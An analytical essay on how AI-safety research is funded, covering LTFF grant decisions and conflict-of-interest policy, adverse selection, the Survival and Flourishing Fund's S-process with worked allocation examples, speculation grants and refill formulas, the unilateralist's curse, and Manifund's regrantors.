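Gleave's case for Adam Shimi, in the Long-Term Future Fund's May 2021 report, is a good example of how these signs could together lead to a grant. Shimi had completed a PhD in 2020 on the theory of distributed computing, which studies how separate computers can work together. He asked for $60,000 to spend a year on independent alignment research. Since mid-2020 he had been working with Hubinger, who was then a guest manager at the fund. Hubinger took no part in the vote or the final discussion.

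Gleave's main evidence was Shimi's review of research on goal-directedness, or what it means for a system to pursue a goal. Gleave found it an excellent introduction that usefully classified the reasons people study the subject. Universities and large AI companies give researchers little reward for explaining other people's work clearly, so Gleave thought this kind of writing deserved more support.

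Shimi also planned to define goal-directedness formally. Gleave doubted that Shimi or anyone else would find a definition that everyone accepted, but thought the attempt was worthwhile because people in AI safety often used words loosely and misunderstood each other. Even an unsuccessful attempt to write an exact definition might expose the assumptions they were making.

Gleave was sceptical of long-term independent research, so the case for the grant also had to include reasons for Shimi to work alone. Shimi had research experience from his PhD, so he needed less supervision than a beginner. Hubinger was mentoring him for about an hour a week, which gave him some accountability and a second opinion. Shimi also wanted to join an organisation eventually, but was finding it hard to get a job during the pandemic.

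Gleave's biggest worry was that Shimi's earlier research had only six citations. The papers had appeared at reasonable conferences, including one of the best in distributed computing, but Gleave did not know that field well enough to judge them. The decision therefore rested mainly on less than a year of writing about alignment. The fund evidently still liked Shimi's work at the end of 2021, when it gave him another $17,355 because he was short of money (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2022, *Long-Term Future Fund*).

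### Funding people the managers knew

Hubinger evaluated that second grant. The published explanation praises Shimi's research and contains no recusal note. The two may have stopped working together by then, and the fund had already disclosed their collaboration in its earlier report. But donors could not tell from the new report whether Hubinger was still working with Shimi when he evaluated the grant.

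Conflicts of interest were common because managers and applicants belonged to the same small community. In February 2020, Habryka asked for public comment on a draft policy in *Request for Feedback*. Under the draft, a manager would withdraw from a decision about a close relative, a current partner, or a partner from the past year. A manager who shared a home with an applicant could still vote, but the fund would make the connection public if it approved the grant. Managers would also have to disclose close friendships and substantial collaborations, such as a joint project that had taken more than 50 hours, but would not have to withdraw. They would not have to disclose ordinary friendships or withdraw because of them. The draft added to a narrower Centre for Effective Altruism policy on direct financial and professional ties.

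Several readers found this too lax. One thought a close friendship or active collaboration should always disqualify a manager from voting. Another pointed out that the LTFF's donors, unlike the few people Open Philanthropy advised, had no private information and needed public disclosure to judge the fund.

Habryka replied that recusal often made decisions worse. Usually only one or two managers understood a project well enough to assess it, and they were also the most likely to know the applicant. The whole team could rarely spend more than an hour on a grant. If those managers withdrew, the others would either take their word for it, which would defeat the purpose of recusal, or turn down a good project. Habryka preferred to seek more references and give the conflicted manager's vote less weight.

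Under the draft, Hubinger would have had to disclose the collaboration but could have voted on Shimi's application. His recusal worked better than Habryka feared, as Gleave was able to assess the application without him. This was partly because Shimi had published a clear review that someone outside the project could read. A theorist with unpublished or highly technical work would have been harder to assess without the manager who knew it best. Hubinger still influenced the decision, since his mentoring was one of the reasons to approve the grant.

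Public reports were the fund's other safeguard, and they weakened over time. Bergal and colleagues said they wrote less about each grant in late 2021 because there were more grants and managers had little time. Bergal later stopped requiring detailed reports and moved to a database of grants, although the fund published some long reports again from 2023. She also defended letting grantees opt out of public reports, arguing that this gave the fund access to better applicants. Between May 2023 and March 2024, 13 grantees with grants totaling $529,819 asked for no public report, and another 25 with grants totaling $790,251 asked for anonymity. Zhang, who suspected that some grantees simply found it annoying to have a public source of funding, had become slightly less willing to make anonymous grants.

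Even a complete set of reports would have told donors only why the fund paid people its managers knew, not whether it had refused equally good strangers. The former manager who replied to Bergal had become sceptical of a system that moved money "primarily within existing social circles with relatively little supervision". The published record does not show how often this led to bad grants. Jonas Vollmer, who ran EA Funds, recalled one case in which the fund may have handled a conflict of interest badly, and said in December 2020 that it had since improved its rules.

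### When other funders have already refused

Unfamiliar applicants posed a different problem, called adverse selection. If other funders reject an applicant because they know something bad about them, the applicant keeps looking until they find a funder who doesn't know it. A fund open to everyone will therefore receive a disproportionate number of these applicants.

Gleave worried about this with PhD students. Governments, universities and supervisors all fund PhDs, so a good student can usually find money elsewhere, and those who ask a small charity are more likely to have tried and failed to get it. In 2021 Gleave nevertheless recommended $250,000 for Amon Elders, who wanted to do a PhD in Britain. Elders had no other funder because his nationality and the application deadlines made him ineligible for most other funding. He eventually received five offers of a place.

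Linchuan Zhang's *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (2023) gives examples of serious problems with applicants and their projects. An academic proposed what looked like a new line of safety research, but a scientist in a neighbouring field told Zhang that such work was already common there. Another applicant had produced nothing with an earlier grant and had not explained why. A different applicant had been turned down by another funder, who told Zhang, when asked, of serious doubts about the project leader's competence. Zhang also investigated rumours about some applicants and found credible evidence of misconduct, such as plagiarism or faked data. Some donors had funded projects because they were confident that the LTFF would do so, although it had already rejected them.

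Zhang changed details and merged some cases to protect the people involved, so the list shows what can go wrong but not how often. Most rejections happened simply because managers did not think the likely results justified the cost. The fund seldom published its reasons because they could include private information or embarrass an applicant, and because a public refusal might lead other funders to copy the LTFF's mistakes. The fund did make mistakes, as when Zhang hesitated over some minor warning signs while another funder went ahead, apparently without the same checks. Zhang was later fairly sure that none of those fears had come true.

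Austin Chen of Manifund doubted that careful screening was worth much effort. If one of 100 projects produces a benefit of 1,000, four do harm of 100 each, and the rest achieve nothing, funding them all gives a net benefit of 600, while a funder who picks the ten that look best may well miss the beneficial one. If instead two projects produce 1,000 each and three do harm of 1,000 each, funding them all gives a net loss of 1,000, and screening becomes essential. Chen believed the first case was closer to reality. Jeff Kaufman, another commenter, replied that an investor in start-ups can lose only the money invested, whereas a charitable funder can end up paying for work that does real damage, for example by handling dangerous information badly.

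Chen's first case probably describes conceptual research better. A theorist who turns out to be wrong or lazy has usually wasted only a stipend and some of their colleagues' time. In 2020 an LTFF manager estimated that fear of serious harm affected fewer than 10% of decisions, but a larger share of those in community building, biosecurity and policy. On this view, the fund could take more risks with an unknown theorist than with an unknown lobbyist.

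Funders could also talk to each other. When Scott Alexander of ACX Grants suggested a private channel for this, Zhang said one was being prepared. Parikh added that the LTFF and a team at Open Philanthropy had already been comparing notes for about a year, though data protection made this hard for most applications. One commenter objected that private warnings can be worse than public ones, because an applicant never learns of them and so cannot respond. If every funder hears the same negative opinion, a researcher may also lose the chance of an independent judgment.

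That second judgment could be a theorist's main reason to apply to the LTFF. Managers could learn a great deal about an applicant from a refusal over faked data, but very little from a refusal by a funder that distrusted conceptual research. They had to find out why the applicant had been refused, often in a few hours and without being able to ask everyone who knew.

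## How does the S-process turn evaluators' opinions into grants?

The S-process can fund a project that only one evaluator likes, because each recommender in an SFF round directs part of the budget and sceptics can't block another recommender's share. Under the LTFF's averaged scores, enough sceptics could outweigh one supporter. This difference could matter a great deal to a theorist whose work most grantmakers find unpromising. But a recommender must have time to understand the application, and the funder must trust that recommender with money.

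Andrew Critch, Jaan Tallinn, Oliver Habryka, Kevin Arlin and Jason Moggridge developed the method, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *S-Process for making grant recommendations*. The "S" stands for simulation. Software calculates which grants would follow from the recommenders' current opinions and a given budget, so everyone can see them before the funder commits any money.

### Curves for applicants and curves for recommenders

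For each round, the funders agree on four to twelve recommenders. In 2021 Tallinn looked for varied outlooks and a mix of new and returning people, and made part of the choice at random.

Each recommender reads applications and draws a curve for each applicant. The curve shows how valuable the next dollar would be once the applicant has already received a certain amount. It slopes downwards, because applicants usually spend their first dollars on whatever matters most. In 2021 recommenders set each curve with three numbers: the value of the first dollar, the amount at which more money would become useless, and how far the line between those points should bend. If the line is straight, the next dollar after x dollars is worth

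v(x) = v₀ × (1 − x/m)

where v₀ is the value of the first dollar and m is the amount at which more money becomes useless. If m is $100,000, for example, the dollar that follows the first $50,000 is worth half as much as the first one.

When the software picks a recommender's next grant, it compares that person's numbers only with each other. Multiplying all of them by ten wouldn't change the grants, so recommenders can't gain influence by inflating every value.

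The funder draws the same kind of curve for each recommender, showing how valuable it would be to let that person direct another dollar. The software then hands out the budget in small steps ($1,000 each in 2021). At each step, it picks the recommender whose next dollar the funder values most and gives the money to the applicant whose next dollar that recommender values most. Every recommender then values that applicant's next dollar less, and the funder values that recommender's next dollar less. The steps continue until the budget runs out. In 2021 recommenders could also put a value on saving money for a later round, and some of the budget went back to the funders this way.

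The recommenders debate the results of the first simulation. They choose topics by approval voting, in which each person can vote for as many topics as they like, and then revise their curves (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). Their numbers become final at the end of the last meeting.

Funders make their decisions after the recommenders have made theirs. In a 2026 conversation with Austin Chen of Manifund, Habryka said this order lets funders see what another million dollars would buy and withdraw if the recommenders' reasoning is poor. Funders can also adjust individual grants. The drawback is that recommenders make their choices without knowing how much money they will direct. In 2021, the recommender with the largest share directed about twice as much as the one with the smallest.

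SFF has also used the curves to show other donors what it left unfunded. Its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) simulated budgets $5 million and $15 million larger. With the extra $15 million, Timaeus would have received another $450,000, more than the $276,000 it actually got. The charity that hosts James Payor would have received another $40,000.

### An example with two recommenders

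Suppose Ana and Ben each direct $30,000, in steps of $10,000. The applicants are a theorist who wants to define what it means for a system to have a goal, a team that tests models for dangerous abilities, and a policy group. The table shows how much Ana and Ben value the first $10,000 for each applicant. For both of them, each further $10,000 to the same applicant is worth two points less than the one before, no matter who gave the earlier money, and no value falls below zero.

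| Applicant | Ana | Ben | Average | Grant under the S-process | Grant under averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorist | 18 | 0 | 9 | $30,000 | $0 |
| Testing team | 11 | 20 | 15.5 | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| Policy group | 7 | 17 | 12 | $10,000 | $20,000 |

Ana and Ben take turns. Ana gives the first $10,000 to the theorist, and Ben gives the second to the testing team. Ana now values another $10,000 for the theorist at 16 and for the testing team, which already has Ben's money, at only 9, so she chooses the theorist again. Ben still slightly prefers the testing team, at 18, to the policy group, at 17, so he gives the testing team another $10,000. Ana gives her last $10,000 to the theorist too, at a value of 14. Ben would value a third $10,000 for the testing team at 16, less than the policy group's 17, so he gives his last $10,000 to the policy group. Ben's value of zero for the theorist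 did not affect the result.

If Ana and Ben pool the $60,000 and always fund the applicant whose next step has the highest average value, the testing team receives the first two steps, at 15.5 and 13.5. The next four go to the policy group at 12, the testing team at 11.5, the policy group at 10, and the testing team at 9.5. The theorist's first step has an average value of 9, so the theorist would receive nothing unless the budget were at least $70,000.

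So one enthusiastic evaluator is enough to get a theorist funded, but only if the funder gives that evaluator money to direct. If the funder had let Ben direct the whole budget, the theorist would have received nothing. Ana also had to prefer the theorist to everything else she could have funded, because nobody shared the cost with her. We can't judge from this example whether she was right.

A harmful project with one supporter gets the same protection. An LTFF manager could give a project a negative score and lower its average, but an SFF recommender who thought a project dangerous could only value it at zero and argue with its supporters. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter about AI, served as a recommender in 2021 and afterward suggested that SFF allow negative values.

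The Survival and Flourishing Fund lets recommenders object publicly to a grant, which it then marks with an asterisk. It marked two grants in its 2025 list: $667,000 for Ovelle Bio, which had at least two objectors, and $30,000 for Zig Zag Technology. None of the conceptual alignment projects had an asterisk.

### The Main, Freedom and Fairness Tracks

In 2024 SFF added two panels of three recommenders, the Fairness Track and the Freedom Track, to its main panel of six. Fairness recommenders look for work that stops morally arbitrary facts from determining people's chances in life, while Freedom recommenders look for work that lets people pursue their own goals without arbitrary interference from those in power. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *S-Process Tracks* (2026), a panel that sought consensus might neglect both values because each tends to be associated with one side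 in politics.

Applicants can flag their proposal for either track, but recommenders on all three tracks can evaluate every eligible application. Applicants are guaranteed eligibility only if they first receive a Speculation Grant.

The 2024 figures below come from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), and the planned 2026 budgets come from the fund's call for applications.

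| Track | Recommenders | 2024 | 2025 | Planned for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 6 | $11.78 million | $14.97 million | $10–20 million |
| Freedom | 3 | $3.29 million | $13.99 million | $2–4 million |
| Fairness | 3 | $2.26 million | $1.80 million | $2–4 million |
| Average of all recommenders | Simulated | $1.69 million | $3.58 million | Not announced |

The Freedom Track's total for 2025 was three and a half times the $4 million upper end of SFF's estimate. Tallinn sets the curves over recommenders, so he evidently wanted to put much more money behind the choices of the track's three members than planned. They also funded work unrelated to freedom. SFF said that recommenders had crossed track boundaries so often that the distinctions between tracks meant less. More than half of the round went to applicants who had flagged neither value, so a theorist working on decision theory, for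 example, did not have to present the work as a contribution to freedom.

The last row of the table shows SFF's own version of the averaging rule, the "Synthetic Mean Recommender", a simulated participant whose curves are the equally weighted average of everyone's. In 2025 it directed about a tenth of the money. It allocated $676,000 to the safety research group FAR AI and $431,000 to the Centre for the Governance of AI, but nothing to PIBBSS or MIRI, which each received more than $1 million from the Freedom Track.

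This resembles the case of Ana's theorist on a larger scale, but the two differ because a grant from one track lowers the value of the next dollar on everyone's curve. After the Freedom Track had given PIBBSS $1 million, even recommenders who liked it may have seen little reason to add more. We therefore can't conclude that PIBBSS would have received nothing if SFF had averaged opinions from the start. The money was also less certain than it looks, because $994,000 of PIBBSS's $1,014,000 was a matching pledge.

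More surprisingly, Wentworth, Lorell, Payor and the other recipients doing plainly conceptual research received $342,000 under the simulated average, almost 10% of its money, compared with 5% of the whole round. Almost all of them had support from both the Main and Freedom Tracks, though the Fairness Track gave them nothing. So in 2025 these theorists did not rely on a single eccentric recommender, and they might well have done just as well under a rule that averaged scores.

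The Eisenstat Research Program is closer to the example. In 2024 its entire $103,000 came from the Freedom Track. In 2025 it received $593,000, with $251,000 from the Main Track, $195,000 from the Freedom Track and $147,000 from the simulated average. The early support may have helped it win over others, but the panel had also changed. The Main Track now included Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, who would probably take such work seriously.

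About a third of the 88 entries on the 2025 list received money from only one track and none from the simulated average. This figure does not show how many entries had only one supporter, because SFF does not publish the amounts that individual recommenders directed.

### Ordered lists at Lightcone Commons

Habryka's new platform, Lightcone Commons, uses the S-process but presents it with ordered lists instead of curves. An evaluator might recommend funding Project Alpha until another dollar there would do no more good than a dollar for Project Beta, then funding both until a dollar for Project Gamma would do as much good. Funders make similar lists of evaluators and can also include projects.

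When several people want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their total budgets. In an example from *Lightcone Commons*, one funder is willing to support a project up to $100,000 and a second up to $150,000. They share the first $100,000, and the second funder pays the remaining $50,000 alone. If their budgets are equal, the first funder pays $50,000 in total and the second pays $100,000. If the second funder's budget is three times as large as the first's, they pay $25,000 and $125,000 respectively.

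This makes popular projects cheaper for each supporter. If a theorist has only one supporter, that supporter pays the full cost, as Ana did. But the platform has no veto, so nobody else can stop the grant.

### How applicants adapt

After the 2021 round, Mowshowitz listed things that would help an applicant, several of which he thought were bad for the world. Applicants did better if they asked for a lot of money and had a simple story about their impact that fitted an established cause. It also helped to know insiders, though not closely enough to create a conflict of interest, and to avoid anything that might make a recommender uncomfortable.

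Asking for more helped applicants partly because of the shape of the curves. Suppose a recommender values the first dollar to any applicant at 10, and the money runs out when the next dollar is worth 4. If the value falls to zero in a straight line, each applicant receives 60% of the amount at which more money becomes useless. An organisation that could use $1 million gets $600,000, while a theorist who needs $100,000 to live on for a year and has no use for more gets $60,000.

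A recommender could correct for this by bending the theorist's curve so that the value stayed high until just before $100,000. Mowshowitz thought such corrections were far from sufficient in 2021. SFF was planning to let recommenders draw any downward-sloping curve they liked, which would make the correction easier but not automatic. An applicant could also avoid the problem by inventing a use for another $100,000, which is the behaviour Mowshowitz was worried about.

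In 2021, none of the recommenders would have spent the whole $9.6 million alone, so an applicant needed to convince only one of them that the project was better than saving the money. By 2024, applicants had to compete with other good projects, and a recommender's first impression of them became more important. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Mowshowitz describes an abundance of worthy applicants in 2024 and even more in 2025.

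### More than 200 applications in 30 hours

SFF told its 2026 recommenders to expect about 30 hours of work. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026), Mowshowitz reported that recommenders faced more than 200 applications even after a first filter, and that the process was "clearly breaking down". Thirty hours divided among 200 applications is nine minutes each, with no time left for meetings. Mowshowitz had consistently spent more than 30 hours, sometimes several times that, and still felt badly short of time, although he already knew the process and many of the applicants. Part of the problem was that SFF made recommenders look at every application more than once.

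In July 2026 Zach, another recommender on that year's Main Track, published a harsher account, *SFF is very suboptimal*. One early task was to spend an hour glancing at 150 to 200 applications, or 18 to 24 seconds each, and scoring them from 0 to 4 for interest. The applications were so long that Zach believed he had not read any in full, and he said recommenders often relied on AI summaries instead. The software was full of bugs and sometimes deleted his changes.

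Zach also found that some recommenders' curves did not match their opinions. One experienced recommender had drawn curves implying that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million, and changed some of them after Zach objected. A colleague who thought he might be that recommender replied that the limit had made more sense in context, but agreed with the rest of the criticism. If experienced people can make this mistake, the final grants, which SFF publishes to the nearest thousand dollars, are less precise than they look.

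Matching pledges made the problem worse. An applicant who agreed to take some of its money as a pledge got a boost in the calculation, because the software counted the outside donations the pledge might attract. Zach suspected that most recommenders did not understand how this worked, and that several had left the settings at their defaults.

Ethan, who runs Survival and Flourishing Corp, the organisation behind SFF's software and grant rounds, corrected several details in a reply. According to the edit log, the software had reverted one of Zach's notes and cut off three others. The bug that had made the first task impossible to complete affected three proposals, and his team fixed it within a day of hearing about it. Staff had chosen the proposals' confusing short names, which Zach had blamed on AI. Recommenders had to skim about 200 proposals but form an opinion on only 50, and they could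 use the software to divide the work among themselves.

Ethan also defended the long application form, arguing that a shorter one would attract more careless applications, which would compete with serious ones for the recommenders' attention. Lightcone Commons requires only four sections, so its experience should provide some evidence of whether this is true.

The reply makes the software failures look smaller than Zach's post suggested, but it does not remove the main problem, which is how little time recommenders have for each proposal. By Ethan's count, the number of proposals rose from about 120 in 2025 to about 200 in 2026. Even a recommender who spent 30 hours solely on the 50 required opinions would have only 36 minutes for each. Mowshowitz thought Zach's specific criticisms were valid but still had a positive view of SFF overall.

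Zach himself guessed that SFF's grants were more than half as valuable as those a better system could make with the same budget. He was judging earlier rounds and the process in general, because Tallinn had not yet decided the 2026 grants.

### Can recommenders game the system?

The easiest way for an evaluator to game the process is to understate the value of a grant that someone else will pay for. In the example of Ana and Ben, suppose that Ana really values the testing team's first $10,000 at 21, not 11, which makes it her favourite. If she says so, the testing team gets $30,000, the policy group $20,000 and the theorist only $10,000. She values those grants at 87 points in total. If she reports 11 instead, Ben pays for the testing team and she can spend all her money on the theorist. The grants are then the same as in the table, and she values them at 95 points.

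Habryka described this trick in his conversation with Chen and gave it as a reason for the funder to act last. The funder can read Ana's notes and ask why she praised the testing team but ranked it so low. If the explanation is unconvincing, the funder can give her less money or leave her out of the next round. Mowshowitz wrote in 2026 that people can game the system a little, but that doing so is obvious and SFF shuts out anyone who tries.

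This testimony from someone who has taken part four times is encouraging, but nobody would have noticed any successful cheating. Checking is also a lot of work. If twelve recommenders each evaluate 50 proposals, the funder has at least 600 curves to look at. Lightcone Commons suggests that a funder who does not already trust any of the evaluators should set aside about ten hours to read their work and watch their discussions. That may be enough time to judge how someone thinks, but not to check every number.

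A recommender can also influence the result without lying, by choosing projects the funder already likes. In *Considerations against s-process philanthropy*, Zach compared the S-process with an ordinary foundation and argued that recommenders have a reason to say what the funder wants to hear, because they compete openly for the funder's trust. Habryka replied that foundation staff have the same temptation and are worse placed to resist it, because they share a reputation and present a united front, whereas in an S-process round people with different worldviews criticise each other in front of the funder.

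Habryka's argument is good if the panel disagrees. It is weaker for highly technical work, where perhaps only one recommender knows enough to criticise a proposal. Lightcone Commons also pays evaluators 2% of the money they direct, which compensates them for their time but gives them another reason to please funders.

### Does the shortage of time hurt theory?

Theory takes a long time to evaluate. Daniel Dewey spent about 100 hours on MIRI's agenda in 2016, more than three times what SFF now expects a recommender to spend on an entire round. A recommender in 2026 cannot give a new mathematical theory of agency that much time. Mowshowitz admitted that even in 2024 and 2025, when he worked well beyond the required hours, he could not seriously investigate every promising applicant and had to rely on rules of thumb.

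Those rules do not necessarily disadvantage theory. Mowshowitz, who sat on the Freedom Track in both years, says he still values agent foundations and other technical research outside the mainstream. A recommender who has followed a theorist's writing for a decade can make a sensible decision in nine minutes. Many of the theorists SFF funded in 2025 already had a record with related funders. The LTFF had funded Wentworth in 2021, Payor had received $266,000 through Lightspeed Grants in 2023, and the Eisenstat programme was in the previous SFF round.

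The shortage of time is therefore likely to hurt unknown theorists much more than established ones. An unknown applicant with a difficult idea needs a recommender to read the proposal slowly, which is what recommenders have the least time to do. A simple plan to train 20 students doesn't need such a slow reading, even when the applicant is unknown. We can't measure this effect because SFF does not publish a list of rejected applicants.

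Conceptual research also suffers when its evaluators keep changing, because a line of work may take several years to succeed or fail. A recommender who saw last year's proposal can at least check whether the applicant has made progress. Zach complained that SFF had no institutional knowledge because it forms a new panel every year, but a commenter called this an overstatement. Typically, three to six of the six to twelve recommenders have served before. The paid staff and the 30 to 40 people who make Speculation Grants also stay from year to year, though nobody is assigned to follow a particular applicant.

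Specialisation might help, since an evaluator who reads 20 proposals in 30 hours has an hour and a half for each, enough to work through part of a technical argument or speak to its author. Habryka told Chen that it was "insane" for SFF to want every recommender to read every application, and Lightcone Commons lets evaluators ignore whole fields. Mowshowitz planned to skip anything outside his main interests.

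Evaluators might all choose not to read the theoretical work. That seemed unlikely in the platform's first round, because its evaluators included Soares and MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both know the subject far better than most grantmakers do. But MIRI has largely turned away from such research, so even expert evaluators may be sceptical of it.

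## What changes when one person can make a grant alone?

A grantor with a personal budget can pay a researcher without persuading anyone else that the work is worthwhile, and could decide within a week. Under the S-process, one enthusiastic recommender can also get a project funded, but the project gets no money until the round ends, and the funder can still change the amount.

Suppose five judges score a risky project from 0 to 10, and it needs an average of 5 to get funded. They give it 9, 2, 2, 1 and 1, an average of 3, so the committee turns it down. If each judge has a separate budget instead, the first judge funds it. That judge may have understood something the other four missed, or may be wrong. The applicant also needs the luck of reaching that judge. If each application goes to one judge at random, the project has a one in five chance of being funded.

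### The Future Fund's regrantors

The Future Fund tried this on the largest scale. By April 2022 it had more than 100 regrantors. According to the *Future Fund June 2022 Update*, they had made 168 grants and investments by mid-June, worth about $31 million. Of these, 110 were for less than $50,000 and totaled only about $2 million. Eleven grants of $500,000 or more accounted for $23 million.

The Future Fund's staff still screened each regrantor's grants for possible harm, conflicts of interest and compliance with charity law, usually within 72 hours. The fund was also less likely to approve grants to organisations that effective altruist donors already supported, because it mainly wanted to fund new things. It looked for regrantors who had no easy access to money, and paid them according to the amount and quality of their grants. Part of their pay depended on whether the fund later supported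 projects their grants had started.

The fund kept its list of regrantors private. This protected them from flattery and constant requests, but a researcher who didn't know a regrantor had no obvious way to find one. Strangers could apply through a separate open call, which lasted three weeks and funded 69 of more than 1,700 applications. The fund planned to review the regrantors' choices systematically from October, but it does not seem to have published a review before FTX collapsed in November.

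### Repaying grantors who guess right

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) started its Speculation Grants the same year. Its *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement* describes about 20 volunteers, whom SFF calls Speculators, with a combined budget of about $4 million. By February 2025 there were about 40, with about $20 million, according to *SFF's Speculation Grants Program*. Speculators who have made their names public include Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI.

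A Speculator can approve a grant as early as a week after the application arrives, though SFF promises no deadline. The grant works as an advance on the main round. SFF pays the difference if the recommenders later decide on a larger amount, and the applicant keeps the full advance if they decide on a smaller one. In 2025, for example, John Wentworth's award exceeded the advance by $58,000, so SFF had only that much left to pay. James Payor's advance was larger than the award, so under this rule SFF would have owed nothing more.

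Lightspeed Grants borrowed the idea in 2023. Applicants who needed an answer within 14 days could ask for a "venture grant", which SFF's Speculators made from their existing budgets.

The direct grantor programme at *Lightcone Commons* has the simplest repayment rule. For example, if a grantor gives a project $10,000 and the next round awards it $50,000, the first $10,000 of the award refills the grantor's budget and the project gets the other $40,000. The project still receives $50,000 in total, but some of it comes sooner. If the round awards nothing, the project keeps its $10,000 and the grantor has $10,000 less to give away.

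This rewards a grantor for spotting early what others later approve. Take a grantor who starts with $100,000 and always spends the whole budget. If later rounds cover every grant in full, the grantor can keep using the same $100,000 indefinitely. If they cover 60% of the money, $60,000 comes back after the first round, $36,000 after the second, and so on. In general, a grantor with a starting budget B, who gets back a share h of each round's spending, eventually gives away

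B ÷ (1 − h)

At 60%, that is $250,000. If later rounds never approve anything the grantor chooses, the total is only $100,000.

Still, repayment adds money for popular projects without reducing what a grantor can spend on projects that nobody else will ever approve. A grantor who starts with $250,000, has 60% of spending repaid, and keeps granting the repaid money can give out $625,000 in total. The unrepaid 40% is $250,000, the same amount that a grantor whose choices never win approval can spend. Unpopular choices do use up the budget faster, and a grantor with no money left can't help the next applicant.

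The stronger pressure on grantors to please others comes from how funders treat them afterwards. Lightcone encourages funders to give larger budgets to grantors whose projects later look highly valuable, and partial refunds to those whose projects only just missed funding. A grantor who wants to keep the role therefore has a reason to avoid a theorist whom the evaluators are likely to reject. We do not yet know how much this matters in practice, because Lightcone limited direct grants in its first round. It eventually wants most successful applicants to receive some money within one or two weeks.

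SFF builds the reward into its formula. After each round, Tallinn chooses a total sum for refilling Speculators' budgets, and the software divides it according to how valuable the recommenders consider each grant:

refill = total sum × (value of this grant ÷ value of all Speculation Grants)

In SFF's example, Alice has a budget of $200,000 and approves $50,000 for the Beta Institute. The recommenders judge that the grant did as much good as $33,000 would have if every dollar had been as valuable as the best dollar in the round. Tallinn has set total refills at three times the combined value of the grants, so Alice's refill is $99,000 and her new budget is $249,000. If the recommenders had thought the grant worthless, she would have received no refill and had $150,000 left. If Alice is also a recommender, SFF leaves out her opinion when it values her grant.

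SFF tells Speculators that they can still spend money on things the round's recommenders are unlikely to value, but a Speculator who does so gives up the refill and any growth in the budget. A reply to *An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)* acknowledges that Speculators have an incentive to predict what the recommenders will favour, without knowing who the recommenders will be. The safest choice is then to fund work that appeals to many kinds of people. Funding a theorist whom only a few possible recommenders would support is riskier, because the refill depends on who is on the next panel.

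Speculators' grants have not always matched the recommenders' preferences. In one 2023 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund reported $2.51 million in earlier grants beyond what the recommenders supported, out of a total of $21.29 million. The $2.51 million includes both Speculation Grants and a grant that Tallinn alone made to MIT, so the Speculators' share could be much smaller.

Repayment is also weak evidence of counterfactual impact. A grantor who backs only projects that the round would have funded anyway is repaid in full, despite only getting them the money sooner. A grantor whose early money paid for the results that persuaded the round has achieved more, but the rule treats both the same.

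Even so, repayment solves a common problem among donors. Normally a small funder has a reason to hold back from a project that a larger funder will probably support, and the project may wait months while each expects the other to pay. If the small funder will get its money back, it can fund the project without waiting for the larger one.

### When a quick grant becomes an entry ticket

Speculation Grants began as a way to get money to people who could not wait. An applicant now also needs one to guarantee that the recommenders will evaluate their application in the main round. Speculators have until two weeks after the application deadline to approve the grant.

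The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) reports that over 95% of applications evaluated in past rounds had received a Speculation Grant. Recommenders can add an application that lacks one, but SFF says this is rare. The figure excludes applications that no Speculator supported and no recommender evaluated. SFF does not publish how many there are, so the share of all applicants who receive a Speculation Grant could be lower.

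An applicant who wants a committee's opinion must usually first convince one person acting alone. That may be easier than it sounds, since there are about 40 Speculators and the applicant needs to convince only one. Enough applicants succeeded in 2026 to overwhelm recommenders such as Mowshowitz. But people with no connections are the most likely to be excluded, because nobody is obliged to investigate a difficult proposal from a stranger.

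Letting one person make a grant alone also changes what the money is for. In *SFF is very suboptimal*, Zach complained that applicants now have to explain why they need money quickly even if they don't. SFF answers part of this complaint in its instructions, since its main application form automatically requests a Speculation Grant. Lightcone Commons dropped the requirement that a direct grantor support a project before evaluators can consider it.

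### More grantors, more mistakes

If many people can each make grants alone, a harmful project can get funded if just one of them mistakes it for a good one. If each grantor who looks at it has a 5% chance of making that mistake, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of n grantors funds it is 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

| Grantors who look at the project | Chance that at least one funds it |
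|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 40 | 87% |

When any one of several grantors can fund a project alone, a bad project is more likely to be funded, because only one of them has to misjudge it. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. Suppose forty grantors decide independently, and each has a 5% chance of mistaking a bad project for a good one. At least one of them would probably fund it (the chance is about 87%), while a committee of five that needed three votes would fund it only about 0.1% of the time. The same figures apply to an excellent project that each grantor has only a 5% chance of recognising, so the committee would almost certainly reject that project too.

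Whether one person should be able to make a grant alone depends on how much damage a bad grant can do. Funding a theorist who fails usually wastes only a stipend, so the case for letting one person decide is stronger in conceptual alignment research than in biosecurity.

SFF's refill formula could make the problem worse. A commenter on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Speculation Grants as an expedited funding source* pointed out that if the formula never gives a grant a negative value, a Speculator could gain by backing a project that is harmful on average but has a small chance of looking extremely valuable. For example, suppose 20 Speculators each give $50,000 and Tallinn sets aside $1 million for refills. If all the grants are equally good, each Speculator gets $50,000 back. Suppose one of them instead picks a project with a 10% chance of being 100 times as valuable as the others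 and a 90% chance of doing harm. That Speculator receives 100/119 of the money, or about $840,000, if the project succeeds and nothing if it fails. The average refill is about $84,000, which is more than the $50,000 for a sensible choice, however bad the harm would be.

A Speculator would behave this way only if they cared more about the size of the budget than about the harm, and SFF chooses its Speculators partly to avoid such people. Speculators are also expected to tell each other about their decisions, which gives a worried colleague a chance to object. SFF describes the whole formula as non-binding, so it could refuse to reward a reckless grant that happened to succeed.

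Lightcone lets the funder decide how much checking each direct grant gets. The funder can review it personally, ask Lightcone's staff to run through a checklist, or let the money go out as soon as possible. More checking protects against bad grants but slows funding, and a funder who refuses whatever looks odd recreates the problem with committees.

### What Manifund's regrantors chose

Manifund's *Where regrantors give* shows how people use this freedom. It lists 331 grants worth $5.1 million since the programme began. In the cycle from the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026, regrantors made 146 grants and spent $2.0 million of a $2.1 million budget. The mean grant was about $14,000, a third of the LTFF's. About half the grants were for $5,000 or less, which would cover a trip to a conference but barely a month of research.

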